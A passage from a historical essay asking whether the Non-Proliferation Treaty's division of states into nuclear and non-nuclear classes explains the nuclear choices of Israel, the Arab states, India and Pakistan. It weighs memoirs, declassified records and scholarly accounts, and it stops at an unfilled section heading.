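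Israel voted for the treaty in 1968 and still supports it for other countries. For *Narratives of the Middle East WMD-Free Zone*, Sabet (2023) interviewed former Israeli officials and experts, who called signing as a non-nuclear-weapon state a red line because nuclear ambiguity deters threats to Israel's existence. They also considered the treaty's safeguards weak and its enforcement unreliable, and noted that four of the five states recognised as having violated it (Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are in the Middle East. One recalled that when Syria ratified the treaty in 1969, it declared that this did not mean recognising Israel.

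Israelis acquired some of these reasons later. Syria had already made its declaration when Israel made its decision in 1970, but most of the cheating was not yet known, so it can explain only why Israel has stayed out since then. The oldest motive is fear of hostile neighbours.

Official statements take the same position. In *Towards a regional dialogue in the Middle East* (2015), a paper for the treaty's 2015 review conference, Israel asked for direct talks among the region's states, decisions by consensus and an agenda covering all their security problems. The paper contains no complaint about the five nuclear-weapon states. A senior official's remarks that spring were consistent with this, and Reuters' *Eyeing Arab ties, Israel to observe nuclear pact meeting* (2015) reported that Israel would consider inspections only once it was at peace.

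Israel does not seem to have called the treaty's two classes discriminatory, though it has complained of discrimination in the IAEA. In 2024 it told the agency that it suffered "long-standing discrimination" because it could not join its natural regional group there, and that Arab states kept singling it out. Its silence about the treaty's classes is only weak evidence that they did not motivate its programme, because Israel could hardly protest at its exclusion from the privileged class without hinting that it had nuclear weapons. What its leaders told American presidents in private is better evidence, and they talked about their enemies there too.

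### The Arab complaint

Arab governments have the opposite grievance. By the spring of 1969 all of them except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had signed the treaty, according to an American memo quoted by Israel National News. They had accepted the lower class, while Israel stayed outside the treaty and built weapons. Bahgat recounts that Arab states, led by Egypt, have pressed Israel since the mid-1970s to disarm, join the treaty and help make the Middle East a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Their complaint about a double standard differs from the discrimination argument because they want Israel to join them in the lower class, which would not require any change to the privileges of the five recognised nuclear states.

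Their best chance to bargain came at the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent. As part of the package, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Resolution on the Middle East* (1995) clearly referred to Israel without naming it. It noted "with concern" that the region still had nuclear facilities without safeguards, and called on every state there that had not yet joined the treaty to do so.

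Little followed, and the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) regretted the lack of progress, this time naming Israel. Diplomats then tried to arrange a regional conference in Helsinki. Israel and several Arab states met five times in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014 to prepare for it, but the talks stopped and Israel blamed the Arab side. The UAE (2025) still listed the conference as a missed opportunity. In June 2025 Israel, which has not joined the treaty, bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which has, and this can only have made the double standard look worse.

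The Arab complaint is strong because, under the 1969 understanding, the United States, the treaty's main sponsor, stopped asking Israel to sign and stopped inspecting its reactor, while Israel's neighbours remained bound. Israel replies that it broke no promise, since it never joined. Sabet's interviewees added that Egypt's foreign ministry pursues the issue for prestige, and one claimed that Egyptian presidents had privately dismissed it as a diplomatic game, though Israelis have an obvious interest in believing this.

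Egypt should be the Arab state most likely to have been pushed towards a bomb by the double standard, because it led the complaint and fought Israel in 1967 and 1973, yet it has not built one. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, predicted in March 1963 that an Israeli bomb would cause the Arabs "profound dismay and frustration" and send them to the Soviet Union for help. In 1995 the Arab states accepted a resolution in return for letting the treaty become permanent, and when it came to nothing, none of them left the treaty. They took the dispute to the IAEA instead, where they asked for another debate on "Israeli nuclear capabilities" in 2025. Sabet's interviewees worried that Saudi Arabia, and perhaps Egypt, might seek nuclear weapons in response to an Iranian bomb, although both countries have lived near an Israeli one for half a century.

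Three Arab members did break the treaty. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes, and Israel accuses Syria of building a hidden military reactor at Dair Alzour. Israel's arsenal may well have influenced Syria, its enemy and neighbour. But the arsenal would have threatened Syria just as much if the treaty had recognised Israel as a sixth nuclear-weapon state, so the reactor alone cannot show that Syria was reacting to the double standard.

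## Did India build the bomb because the treaty left it out?

India's nuclear programme is the one that the treaty's inequality is most likely to have caused. Unlike Israel, India complained openly about the two classes for decades, and it exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, four years after the treaty entered into force. It tested again in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. That autumn Jaswant Singh (1998), then the prime minister's senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs, defended the tests to foreign readers in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He blamed the decision to test partly on the 1995 conference that had made the treaty permanent. But Indian governments had been making choices about nuclear explosives since 1964, and the treaty cannot have influenced all those choices equally.

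### China's bomb and the search for protection

China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964. Indian officials disagreed about how to respond. As Sagan recounts, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that the country could build a bomb in eighteen months and an arsenal of fifty for less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because he thought the estimated cost, $42–84 million, was too high. As a compromise with the bomb's supporters in his party, he allowed secret work on a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The scientists were to prepare until they could set one off within six months of a political decision.

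Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor as atomic energy chief, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and ordered the work to stop while the treaty was taking shape, though some scientists may have carried on. This timing counts against the idea that the treaty drove the programme. India had authorised the work when serious talks on the treaty had hardly begun, and if being left out had been the motive, the work should have sped up in 1967 and 1968.

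India also made no attempt to test a bomb before the treaty's cut-off date. On Bhabha's timetable, a crash programme begun after the Chinese test would have produced a bomb in the spring of 1966, early enough to make India a nuclear-weapon state under the definition that negotiators later adopted, but Sagan finds no evidence of such a programme. American intelligence doubted that India could have tested before 1967 or 1968, and nobody in Delhi could have known what the cut-off date would be.

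The government looked for protection against China instead, though accounts differ on how hard it tried. In a speech to parliament reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *South Asia Nuclear Crisis* (1998), Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee said in 1998 that India had sought security guarantees in the 1960s, failed to get them, and therefore made clear that it could not sign the treaty. Sagan describes a much less consistent effort, in which Indian officials rejected a guarantee from any single power as incompatible with non-alignment, refused to host foreign bases and publicly doubted that any guarantee was credible. These accounts could both be right if India wanted protection from both superpowers without becoming the ally of either. Shastri's successor, Indira Gandhi, sent her secretary L. K. Jha to Moscow and Washington in the spring of 1967 to ask for roughly that, and he returned without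 a commitment.

The nuclear powers did offer Security Council Resolution 255, which the Council adopted on 19 June 1968 by ten votes to none. It recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear-weapon state would require the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, to act immediately, and it welcomed the intention of certain states to assist a victim. India abstained, as did Pakistan, France, Brazil and Algeria.

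The resolution gave India little reason to reconsider the treaty. Its promise of assistance covered only states that had joined the treaty, and it committed nobody to fight. Any permanent member could also veto action by the Council. The government on Taiwan still held China's seat in 1968, but Beijing took it over in 1971, which gave a veto to the country India feared most. India's refusal is little evidence that exclusion motivated it, because a government that feared attack and had no interest in status could also have turned this guarantee down.

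India's negotiators at the Geneva talks objected to the inequality itself. In 1965 India and other non-aligned countries had proposed that the nuclear powers give up their arsenals in return for restraint by everyone else. The superpowers' draft kept the restraint on other countries but dropped the requirement to disarm. It also barred India from carrying out peaceful nuclear explosions while leaving the five nuclear powers free to do so. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, seems to have minded this ban more than the rest. He told the committee in 1967 that countries with civil nuclear industries could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons, but not in the peaceful development of atomic energy. The comparison with South Africa's racial laws is therefore about as old as the treaty. Trivedi may have been protecting a route to the bomb, because a peaceful nuclear explosive works by the same physics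 as a weapon.

Indira Gandhi told parliament in April 1968 that India would be "guided entirely by our self-enlightenment and the considerations of national security". India abstained when the General Assembly approved the treaty that June and never signed it, but it did not build a bomb for the next few years.

### The explosion of 1974

Sarabhai died at the end of 1971. Scientists who wanted a nuclear explosion then began to lobby Indira Gandhi and allied themselves with the defence laboratories, which could make the shaped explosive charges the device needed. Gandhi approved its construction in 1972 and the test early in 1974. On 18 May 1974 the scientists exploded the device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan.

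Nobody has firm evidence of why Indira Gandhi approved the test. According to Sagan, even scientists who pushed for it admit they cannot tell whether domestic politics was her main motive, because she asked no questions at the decisive meetings and never explained her decision.

Sagan thinks domestic politics is the best explanation. Gandhi consulted a few advisers and nuclear scientists but did not ask the armed forces how a nuclear weapon would affect their plans. Her defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion and her foreign minister two days before. The government had no programme of further tests ready and was unprepared when Canada immediately ended its nuclear assistance. But it badly needed good news, because India was in a severe recession, riots had broken out in several regions, and Gandhi was crushing a national railway strike. In June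 pollsters found that 91 percent of literate adults had heard of the explosion, and that 90 percent of those were personally proud of it. Gandhi's support rose by a third within a month, which the polling institute attributed partly to the suppression of the strike. She later denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, though she conceded that the test "would have been useful for elections".

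This evidence explains the timing of the test better than the decision to build the device. When Gandhi approved construction in 1972, she had recently won a war against Pakistan and two rounds of elections, so she had little need for a popular gesture. The scientists' lobbying better explains that decision. Leaving the generals out is also weaker evidence against a security motive than Sagan suggests, since a leader can fear China and still prefer to keep a secret from her own army.

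Neither version gives the treaty much of a role, and the way India presented the explosion makes it less likely that exclusion was the motive. The treaty treats all nuclear explosives alike, so India had done what non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to do. Yet Gandhi's government insisted that the device was peaceful and that India had no nuclear weapons. A government that wanted the status the treaty had denied it is unlikely to have disclaimed that status just after exploding a nuclear device. The treaty could still have mattered if India was asserting its right to peaceful explosions, which was Trivedi's grievance, but no known record of Gandhi's decision supports this.

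India then went 24 years without another test. In *India's Nuclear Odyssey*, Kennedy argues that India sought and received implicit support against China from the superpowers in the 1960s and 1970s, which made a bomb less urgent. If so, Jha's failure to bring back a formal guarantee mattered less than it seemed to. His account also explains why India demonstrated a capability in 1974 and then left it largely unused, which is hard to explain if the motive was either an acute threat or anger at the treaty.

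### How suppliers responded

The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporters of nuclear technology concluded that their rules were too loose, and in 1975 seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Canada, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for sales. These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed that any buyer outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. India would not accept safeguards on its military facilities, so it lost access to most of the world's nuclear trade.

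If denying states technology drives them to build their own, it should have done so in India. Abdul Kalam, who ran the defence research organisation and later became president, told reporters after the 1998 tests that it had. He said foreigners had refused India a supercomputer and rocket engines, and India had made its own. "No one can trouble us technologically," he added. According to the Acronym Institute, the atomic energy department and Kalam's organisation also announced that all the nuclear material in the tests was Indian.

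Kalam was boasting, and he had just been asked about sanctions, so he had good reason to make light of them. His two examples, supercomputers and rocket engines, fall under export controls separate from the treaty. The United States and its partners could have applied those controls even if the treaty had never divided states into classes. The denials also came after the 1974 explosion, so they cannot explain it, but they may have strengthened the people who wanted a larger programme. Sagan describes a civilian nuclear industry that had cost overruns and safety problems and joined the bomb's supporters to justify its funding. Losing foreign suppliers presumably made those problems worse and gave the industry's leaders a patriotic excuse for them.

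Kennedy argues that India had a de facto nuclear arsenal by the late 1980s. Soviet support was fading, and Rajiv Gandhi's diplomacy had failed. That diplomacy included a 1988 plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons in stages, which the nuclear powers ignored. Their refusal to accept equal rules may have contributed to the arsenal, because India had hoped that disarmament would remove the threat from its neighbours. But Pakistan was also close to having a bomb by then, as its chief nuclear scientist more or less admitted in a 1987 interview.

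### The permanent treaty and the test ban

The conference of May 1995 made a fixed-term treaty permanent, but India's legal position did not change because it remained outside the treaty. Singh still calls 1995 a watershed. In his view, India could have kept an untested nuclear option for as long as the world regarded nuclear weapons as temporary. He argues that the extension made five countries' arsenals legitimate for good and left India no choice but to arm openly. Nobody else so close to the decision has claimed as clearly that the treaty's inequality led India to move from a nuclear option to an arsenal. But Singh also complains that the full implications of the extension "were debated neither in India nor abroad". It would be odd for an event that forced India to arm itself to have caused so little discussion there.

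Within months the government of P. V. Narasimha Rao was preparing a test at Pokhran. American satellites detected the work, and Rao called off the test in December 1995 under pressure from Washington. In an August 1998 interview in *The Pralay Mythology*, the Indian security scholar Kanti Bajpai told Ghosh about the satellites and a feeling in Delhi that the economy was still too weak. He also said there was evidence of a plan to test in 1982, which could not have been a response to the extension.

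By late 1995 India also faced the prospect of a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which diplomats in Geneva were trying to finish in 1996. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions by any state and does not divide its members into nuclear and non-nuclear classes, but India still called it discriminatory. India argued that the established powers had already carried out some 2,000 explosions and could go on improving their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments, while a newcomer needed test explosions. Early in 1996 it proposed tying the ban to a timetable for disarmament. The Acronym Institute noted that India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said 1996 would be "a testing time for all of us", joking about the press reports from Pokhran, India's nuclear test site.

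On 20 June she told the conference that India would not accept the text of the test-ban treaty. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) records her objection that the ban no longer seemed comprehensive or aimed at disarmament. She also cited national security as a reason, which India had not done before in these talks. Eight days later the negotiators added a clause that the treaty would enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, ratified it.

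Singh calls this clause coercive and particularly resents that China had insisted on it. The clause made India's refusal more conspicuous, because the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, but it cannot have caused the refusal, which came first. Nor did it bind India to anything, since India could protect its freedom to test by not ratifying. In the United Nations (1996) record of that August's debate, India's envoy Prakash Shah said the clause contained "an element of implied coercion", but he also complained that it gave 44 countries "an unwanted veto".

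Bajpai believed that India had never intended to accept the ban. It had co-sponsored a UN resolution in favour of one in 1993, but as he remembered it, the foreign secretary did not then expect a treaty for at least a decade. Once a treaty came within reach, India turned against it. RFE/RL (1996) quoted the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, calling India "insincere" and accusing it of merely wanting to keep its nuclear option. Ledogar was hardly neutral, but Bajpai is Indian and has no obvious interest in agreeing with him.

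Vajpayee's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took office in March 1998. Its predecessor had demanded an Indian bomb after China's test in 1964, before the treaty existed. In May 1996, a month before the disputed clause existed, Vajpayee reportedly ordered a test during his first government, which lasted only thirteen days, but dropped the plan when he saw that he would lose his majority. India conducted three tests on 11 May 1998 and two on 13 May. Kalam's scientists had received their orders about thirty days beforehand, so the new government must have decided within a few weeks of taking power.

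### A letter to Clinton and an essay for everyone else

In his letter to President Clinton explaining the tests, Vajpayee pointed to two neighbours without naming them. He wrote that one, evidently China, was a nuclear-armed state that had attacked India in 1962 and then helped the other, evidently Pakistan, to become a secret nuclear power. He added that the second neighbour had attacked India three times in fifty years and had sponsored terrorism for the past ten. He did not mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its extension, and came closest when he assured Clinton that India was willing to take part in "non-discriminatory" disarmament. The slightly different text that an Indian newspaper printed also gives China and Pakistan as the reasons and does not mention the treaty.

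Vajpayee did not write the letter for publication. Official briefings in Delhi had carefully avoided naming the source of the threat, as Frontline pointed out, until someone leaked the letter to the New York Times. The leak caused a row with China, and Outlook India's *Rogue Letter* reported that the Indian government was angry with Washington over it. Vajpayee had told Clinton something he was unwilling to say in public, which makes it more credible than a speech. Still, he was asking for understanding from a president who was about to impose sanctions, and criticizing the treaty would have been a poor way to get it, because Clinton's diplomats had led the campaign to make the treaty permanent.

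The prime minister gave parliament a fuller explanation on 27 May. He complained about the treaty's permanent extension and said that national security had guided the government's choice (Parliament of India, 1998). He also called India's new status "India's due, the right of one-sixth of human-kind". India had refused the title of nuclear-weapon state in 1974, but he now claimed it and insisted that it was not "a status for others to grant", although the treaty defines who may hold it. By 1998 at least, then, rank mattered to the people who ordered the tests, or they thought it mattered to their voters.

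Singh's essay gives the treaty much more space, but its title is misleading. His phrase "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" refers to the divide between states that live under nuclear protection and states that do not. He describes a protected zone that runs from Vancouver to Vladivostok and also includes Japan, South Korea and Australia, leaving out only Africa and southern Asia. This puts Japan and South Korea among the privileged, although they belong to the lower class under the treaty. Singh's central grievance is that India had neither a bomb that others recognised nor an ally's bomb to rely on. A nuclear guarantee from an ally would have met that grievance, at least in principle, without changing the treaty.

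Singh himself writes that India's motive "remains security". He rejects domestic politics as the motive, arguing that a government looking for votes could have exploded one simple device, whereas India tested a range of them, including what its scientists described as a thermonuclear bomb. The range of tests shows that the scientists had prepared thoroughly, but not why politicians let them go ahead that spring.

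Others in India did not believe in the threat. Former finance minister Palaniappan Chidambaram told parliament that the government had "invented" it with another election in mind. A critic in Himal argued that India was militarily more secure in 1998 than a decade earlier, since relations with China had improved. The critic dismissed the fight against "nuclear apartheid" as also being an excuse.

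### How historians explain the tests

The political scientist Sumit Ganguly and other scholars explain India's bomb mainly by threats from China and Pakistan. Chakma (2005) sets out the same explanation for both India and Pakistan, that each acquired nuclear weapons because it faced an acute threat. This explanation fits well with 1964, when the explosives work began, and with the late 1980s. It does not easily explain the ten years between China's first test and India's, or India's refusal of a test ban that might have helped India. Bajpai pointed out that India had proved a design in 1974 and Pakistan had not, so a ban would have preserved India's advantage.

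Kennedy partly answers this by treating the bomb as a substitute for diplomatic protection. In his account, India could wait as long as the superpowers quietly backed it, and it stopped waiting when Soviet support disappeared and its own initiatives failed. Unlike a simple threat explanation, this explains why India held back in one decade and built an arsenal in another while facing the same neighbours. It explains less well why India needed to test openly in 1998, when it already had weapons that Pakistan and China could be expected to know about.

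Perkovich (2001), in *India's Nuclear Bomb*, gives more weight to domestic politics and to India's desire for standing in the world. Nuclear scientists with direct access to the prime minister play a large part in his history. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, the main influences on Indian policy were present from the creation of the nuclear programme, which would place them about twenty years before the treaty. Bajpai similarly traced the prestige of nuclear science in India to Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, who saw it as a field in which a poor new country could rank with the most advanced.

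One of Bajpai's stories suggests that Indian strategists cared about equality with China. At a debate in the National Defence College, he argued that India had no military need for nuclear weapons against China. K. Subrahmanyam, the country's most influential advocate of the bomb, more or less agreed, but said India needed them so that any border settlement would look like a free agreement between equals. Bajpai was on the other side of the argument and is the only source for the exchange, and he may have misremembered it. The treaty did make the inequality official by classing China, but not India, as a nuclear-weapon state, but Indians would have noticed China's bomb without the treaty.

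These explanations overlap more than their authors' disagreements suggest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence*, India tested in 1998 because its leaders had newly agreed that the weapons were essential for security and because the public craved recognition, and another government might have tested sooner or later. Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, wrote in a chapter published by Brookings (2016) that they resulted from long-running differences over rules. None of this means that the programme began because of the treaty.

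### A closing door or an insult?

India could have tested in the 1990s because it resented rules it found insulting, because a test ban was coming, or both. If resentment was the reason, India should have gone on rejecting the rules, since they had not changed. But if it was trying to test before the ban, it should have stopped objecting once it had the data it needed.

India softened its opposition to the test ban treaty after its own tests. Within days of the explosions, it announced a moratorium on further tests and offered to make the commitment formal. Singh wrote that India already accepted the substance of the treaty, which he had just described as coercive, and that "all that remains is its actual signature". The scientists reported that the tests had given them enough data to improve their computer simulations and to move on to experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.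 India had accused the five nuclear-weapon states of reserving this same advantage for themselves. India never signed the treaty, but its position still changed much more than we would expect if it had acted out of resentment.

The deadline also explains the cluster of activity after 1995 better than any change in the threat from China. Rao prepared a test as the Geneva talks entered their last year, and Vajpayee tried to hold one the following May. By 1998 the pressure had eased somewhat, because the test ban could not take effect without India. But the test-ban treaty provided for a 1999 conference on speeding up ratification, where India could expect pressure to ratify. The BJP's victory probably explains the exact month of the 1998 tests better than any deadline does.

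The evidence supports the middle version of the claim, but only for the 1998 tests. The prospect of a test ban seems to have hastened a step that many Indian officials already wanted. It is harder to say how much of that effect to blame on the two-tier structure, since the test ban applies the same prohibition to everyone. But the nuclear powers had promised the ban to win the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and together the two treaties threatened to fix the existing distribution of nuclear capability. Singh may also be right that the extension persuaded some of his colleagues to stop waiting for disarmament, and cabinet papers from 1995 to 1998 could settle the point. The strong version fails because India's interest in the bomb, its first explosives work and the BJP's commitment all came before 1968.

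### What India gained by waiting

The United States began to bring India back into nuclear trade seven years after the tests. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on civil nuclear cooperation, partly because Washington saw India as a counterweight to China. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and continue its moratorium on testing. It did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, give up any weapons or stop making more.

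The deal required an exception to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's most important condition, that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The group, which had formed in response to India's first nuclear explosion, works by consensus. Several of its smaller members resisted, but it granted India a waiver on 6 September 2008. Critics noted that India could now import uranium for its power stations and keep more of its own for bombs.

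India accepted the waiver even though it neither changed the treaty's two classes nor made India a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. This suggests Indian leaders cared more about how the rules treated India than about whether the rules were equal. Non-nuclear-weapon states that had kept their promises had more reason to feel cheated, because India had obtained the same civilian technology while keeping the bomb.

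India's example could encourage other governments to build the bomb first and wait for the rules to change, but few could expect the same result. India waited 34 years after its first explosion for its deal, and it had things to offer that few other states could match, above all a huge market and its usefulness to Washington against China. Pakistan, which had also built the bomb outside the treaty, asked for a similar deal and did not get one.

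## Was Pakistan answering the treaty or India?

Pakistan never signed the treaty either, and its officials have long called it discriminatory. But for decades they also said that Pakistan would sign if India did. This was their only condition, whereas India wanted the five nuclear powers to disarm before it would join. A government that built the bomb because it resented the treaty's lower class would be very unlikely to offer to join that class if India did. If Pakistan meant these offers, they are strong evidence that such resentment was not its motive.

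### Defeat and the Multan meeting

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto wanted a Pakistani bomb before the treaty existed. In 1965, as foreign minister, he told the Manchester Guardian that if India made one, Pakistan would too, even if its people had to "feed on grass and leaves". Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier, writes in *Eating Grass* (2012), his history of Pakistan's nuclear programme, that Bhutto was one of only a few Pakistanis who then thought the bomb essential.

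One of the others was Munir Ahmad Khan, a Pakistani engineer at the IAEA. A 1964 visit to India's Canadian-supplied research reactor had worried him, according to Rajiv (2014), a review of Feroz Khan's book. In December 1965 Bhutto arranged for him to meet President Ayub Khan in London and argue for buying reprocessing technology, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Ayub refused because the country was poor, according to Rajiv's review. Farhatullah Babar, a former official of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, adds in a book extract published by Dawn in January 2026 that Ayub was counting on China's "nuclear umbrella".

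Ayub had less reason to count on Washington. Zafar Khan (2012), in *Pakistan and The NPT*, points out that Pakistan had joined two American-backed alliances in the 1950s but got an arms embargo instead of help in its 1965 war with India. He also describes Pakistan as an early supporter of the treaty. Ayub could have ordered a bomb while diplomats were drafting the treaty, but he had turned the idea down.

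In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a war, and East Pakistan, home to more than half of Pakistan's population, became Bangladesh. China put no pressure on India's border. Bhutto took power that month, and on 20 January 1972 he gathered the country's scientists in Multan. In Babar's account, he recalled the surrender, said that India was building nuclear weapons, and asked whether they could match it. Some shouted that they could do it in five years, others in less. I. H. Usmani, the head of the atomic energy commission, told Bhutto that Pakistan had no metallurgists and no steel industry. Bhutto gave the scientists three years and replaced Usmani with Munir Ahmad Khan at the same meeting.

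Babar was not there, and his account, which draws on scientists' memories, does not mention the treaty. That omission proves little by itself, because a president trying to rouse a crowd would not have dwelt on legal classifications. But the timing also suggests that Pakistan was answering India rather than the treaty. The treaty had been in force for almost two years and its terms had not changed, whereas Pakistan had just lost a war to India.

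Business Standard objected in a review of *Eating Grass* that India had no bomb in January 1972. This is a fair point against the simple story that Pakistan copied an Indian weapon. Bhutto was responding to an Indian army that had just beaten his own and to a bomb he expected India to build. His response is explained by fear of India, not by the treaty's two classes of states.

### After India's explosion

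Bhutto began negotiating for a French reprocessing plant in 1973, so Pakistan's programme was under way before India's nuclear test in May 1974. The test gave it urgency and political support. Feroz Khan writes that the defeat of 1971 and the Indian test turned a minority opinion into a national consensus. Hossain (1996), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) An India-Pakistan Comparative Perspective*, suggests that the weapons work may have started in earnest only after the test.

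Pakistan also acquired a second route to the bomb, through enriched uranium. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, and he stole its plans for the machines. By 1976 he was running a laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, according to the Nuclear Museum. American intelligence was watching for plutonium and learned of the enrichment work only in 1978, after British customs officials noticed suspicious purchases.

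France cancelled the reprocessing contract that same year because of American pressure and its own growing suspicion that Pakistan wanted a weapon. Work at Kahuta had begun two years earlier, so this refusal of technology did not push Pakistan to start building its own. Foreign controls mostly slowed Pakistan down. Feroz Khan made this point at a discussion summarised in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Eating Grass* (2012), noting that the international rules "grew teeth" just as the programme was getting started.

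Domestic rivalries also shaped the work. The army became involved only after General Zia ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977. A. Q. Khan's laboratory competed with the atomic energy commission for two decades, and Mansoor Ahmed argues in *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* that this competition determined many of the country's nuclear choices. The competition helps explain why a poor country pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium, but it arose within a programme Bhutto had already ordered.

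The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents, suggests what might have stopped Pakistan's program. In March 1979, Ambassador Arthur Hummel reviewed the options. He thought that export controls would only delay the program and that nobody could negotiate mutual guarantees between India and Pakistan. That left an outside guarantee against India. Two senior officials proposed $290 million in military and economic aid to calm Pakistan's fears, but their superiors rejected this as a bribe that Congress would never approve. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter offered $400 million. Zia called it "peanuts" and asked for more money and a guarantee against Indian attack.

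He did not get the guarantee, so nobody knows whether he would have given up the bomb for it. He had nothing to lose by asking, and he could have accepted it and kept working on the bomb in secret. Still, he was asking Washington for protection from India, and the treaty's ranking of states played no part in the proposed deal.

### The offers to join

During Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher's visit in March 1979, Foreign Minister Agha Shahi said that Pakistan would support a South Asian zone free of nuclear weapons. If India refused, Pakistan would accept a joint declaration with the same aim or, failing that, inspections of each other's facilities. In an old news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, a Pakistani spokesman listed seven proposals to India, including that the two countries sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty simultaneously. In June 1991 Prime Minister Nawaz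 Sharif suggested that the United States, the Soviet Union and China meet with India and Pakistan to agree on a nuclear-free region. The reasoning, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1991), was that earlier attempts had failed because India pointed to China and China pointed to the Soviet Union.

Ishtiaq Ahmad, a Pakistani scholar who had campaigned for nuclear tests, wrote *Call from Chagai & Pokhran* soon after his country carried them out. He calls the treaty "totally discriminatory", yet writes that before May 1998 Pakistan had no objection to signing it, "provided India signed it first", because Pakistan had never sought global power or prestige. Ahmad presented his country's bomb as an answer to India, even though he disliked the treaty as much as any Indian critic did and so had every incentive to present the bomb as a protest against it.

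The objection is that Pakistan risked little by making these offers. India was bound to refuse, since China would keep its weapons whatever Pakistan signed. Prime Minister Morarji Desai refused in June 1979 and rejected the nuclear-free zone outright. He told the American ambassador that he had already promised not to build nuclear weapons and that a matching promise from Pakistan would be as good as an agreement. Pakistan could then look reasonable, blame India and continue its nuclear work. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that Pakistan offered to sign while it was still developing weapons. *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues that Pakistan may have been a covert nuclear power as early as 1979.

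Pakistani officials were certainly willing to mislead. The spokesman who listed the seven proposals also declared that Pakistan "neither has nor intends to manufacture nuclear weapons", and Shahi told Christopher that his country was not capable of pursuing a nuclear option. When Hummel showed Zia satellite photographs of Kahuta in January 1979, Zia called them ridiculous and invited American experts to visit any site in Pakistan. The Americans could test that promise without India's help, but when Hummel tried to take up the invitation in February, the foreign ministry refused on the grounds that India did not allow inspections either.

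So the offers are poor evidence that Pakistan would have disarmed, but they do suggest that its quarrel was with India. If Pakistan had only wanted a condition that would never be met, it could have demanded disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states, an excuse that had already worked for India. Pakistan instead named India. It may have done so partly for tactical reasons, since it wanted American aid and had little to gain by attacking America's arsenal. But Shahi told Christopher much the same in private. The notes of their meeting record him complaining "in several different ways" of a double standard between India and Pakistan over arms sales and reprocessing, but record no complaint about the five.

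Pakistan also made joining the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty conditional on India joining, as it had with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the test ban has no privileged class. SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control* notes that Pakistan was passive in the mid-1990s, when it could have benefited from taking the initiative to sign the ban. If two classes of members had been the obstacle, Pakistan should have found the test ban much easier to sign than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

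A few Pakistanis wanted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without waiting. Zafar Khan describes a debate around the 1995 conference in which one group favoured signing for the sake of aid and the country's image, and pointed out that Pakistan could withdraw later. Their opponents condemned the treaty's discrimination but also argued that Pakistan needed the bomb to deter India and offset the larger Indian army, and the government did not sign.

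### Seventeen days in May 1998

On 13 May 1998, two days after India's first tests that month, Sharif convened his defence committee, where A. Q. Khan and Samar Mubarakmand of the atomic energy commission each wanted his own organisation to lead a Pakistani test, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Ahmad, who says he followed the government's decisions from the inside, dates Sharif's go-ahead to 21 May. The scientists needed a week to prepare, and on 28 May Pakistan announced five explosions in the Chagai hills of Baluchistan. It carried out a sixth two days later.

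The decision to test was less automatic than its speed suggests. Ahmad complains that former generals and serving bureaucrats opposed testing, while parliament and most of the public favoured it. India's government was also making threats over Kashmir, which both countries claim. Ahmad says that on the night before the tests, India was preparing to bomb the Kahuta laboratory. He was a partisan and offers no proof, but Pakistani leaders could have believed it. Feroz Khan lists fear of such a strike among the beliefs that dominate Pakistani nuclear thinking.

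None of these pressures came from the treaty. Sharif criticised it mostly after the tests. Shortly before them, he said that India had made the global non-proliferation agreements irrelevant for Pakistan. In an interview on 8 June, he accused the established nuclear powers of "double standards" and called the treaty discriminatory. Pakistani officials had criticised the treaty's discrimination since the 1970s, as Zafar Khan records, so Ahmad oversimplifies in saying that Pakistan began to see the matter "in global perspective" only once it had tested. But the complaint became more prominent when Pakistan had tests to defend, which fits the weak version of the claim, that the inequality was only a justification.

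### Grievances over unequal treatment

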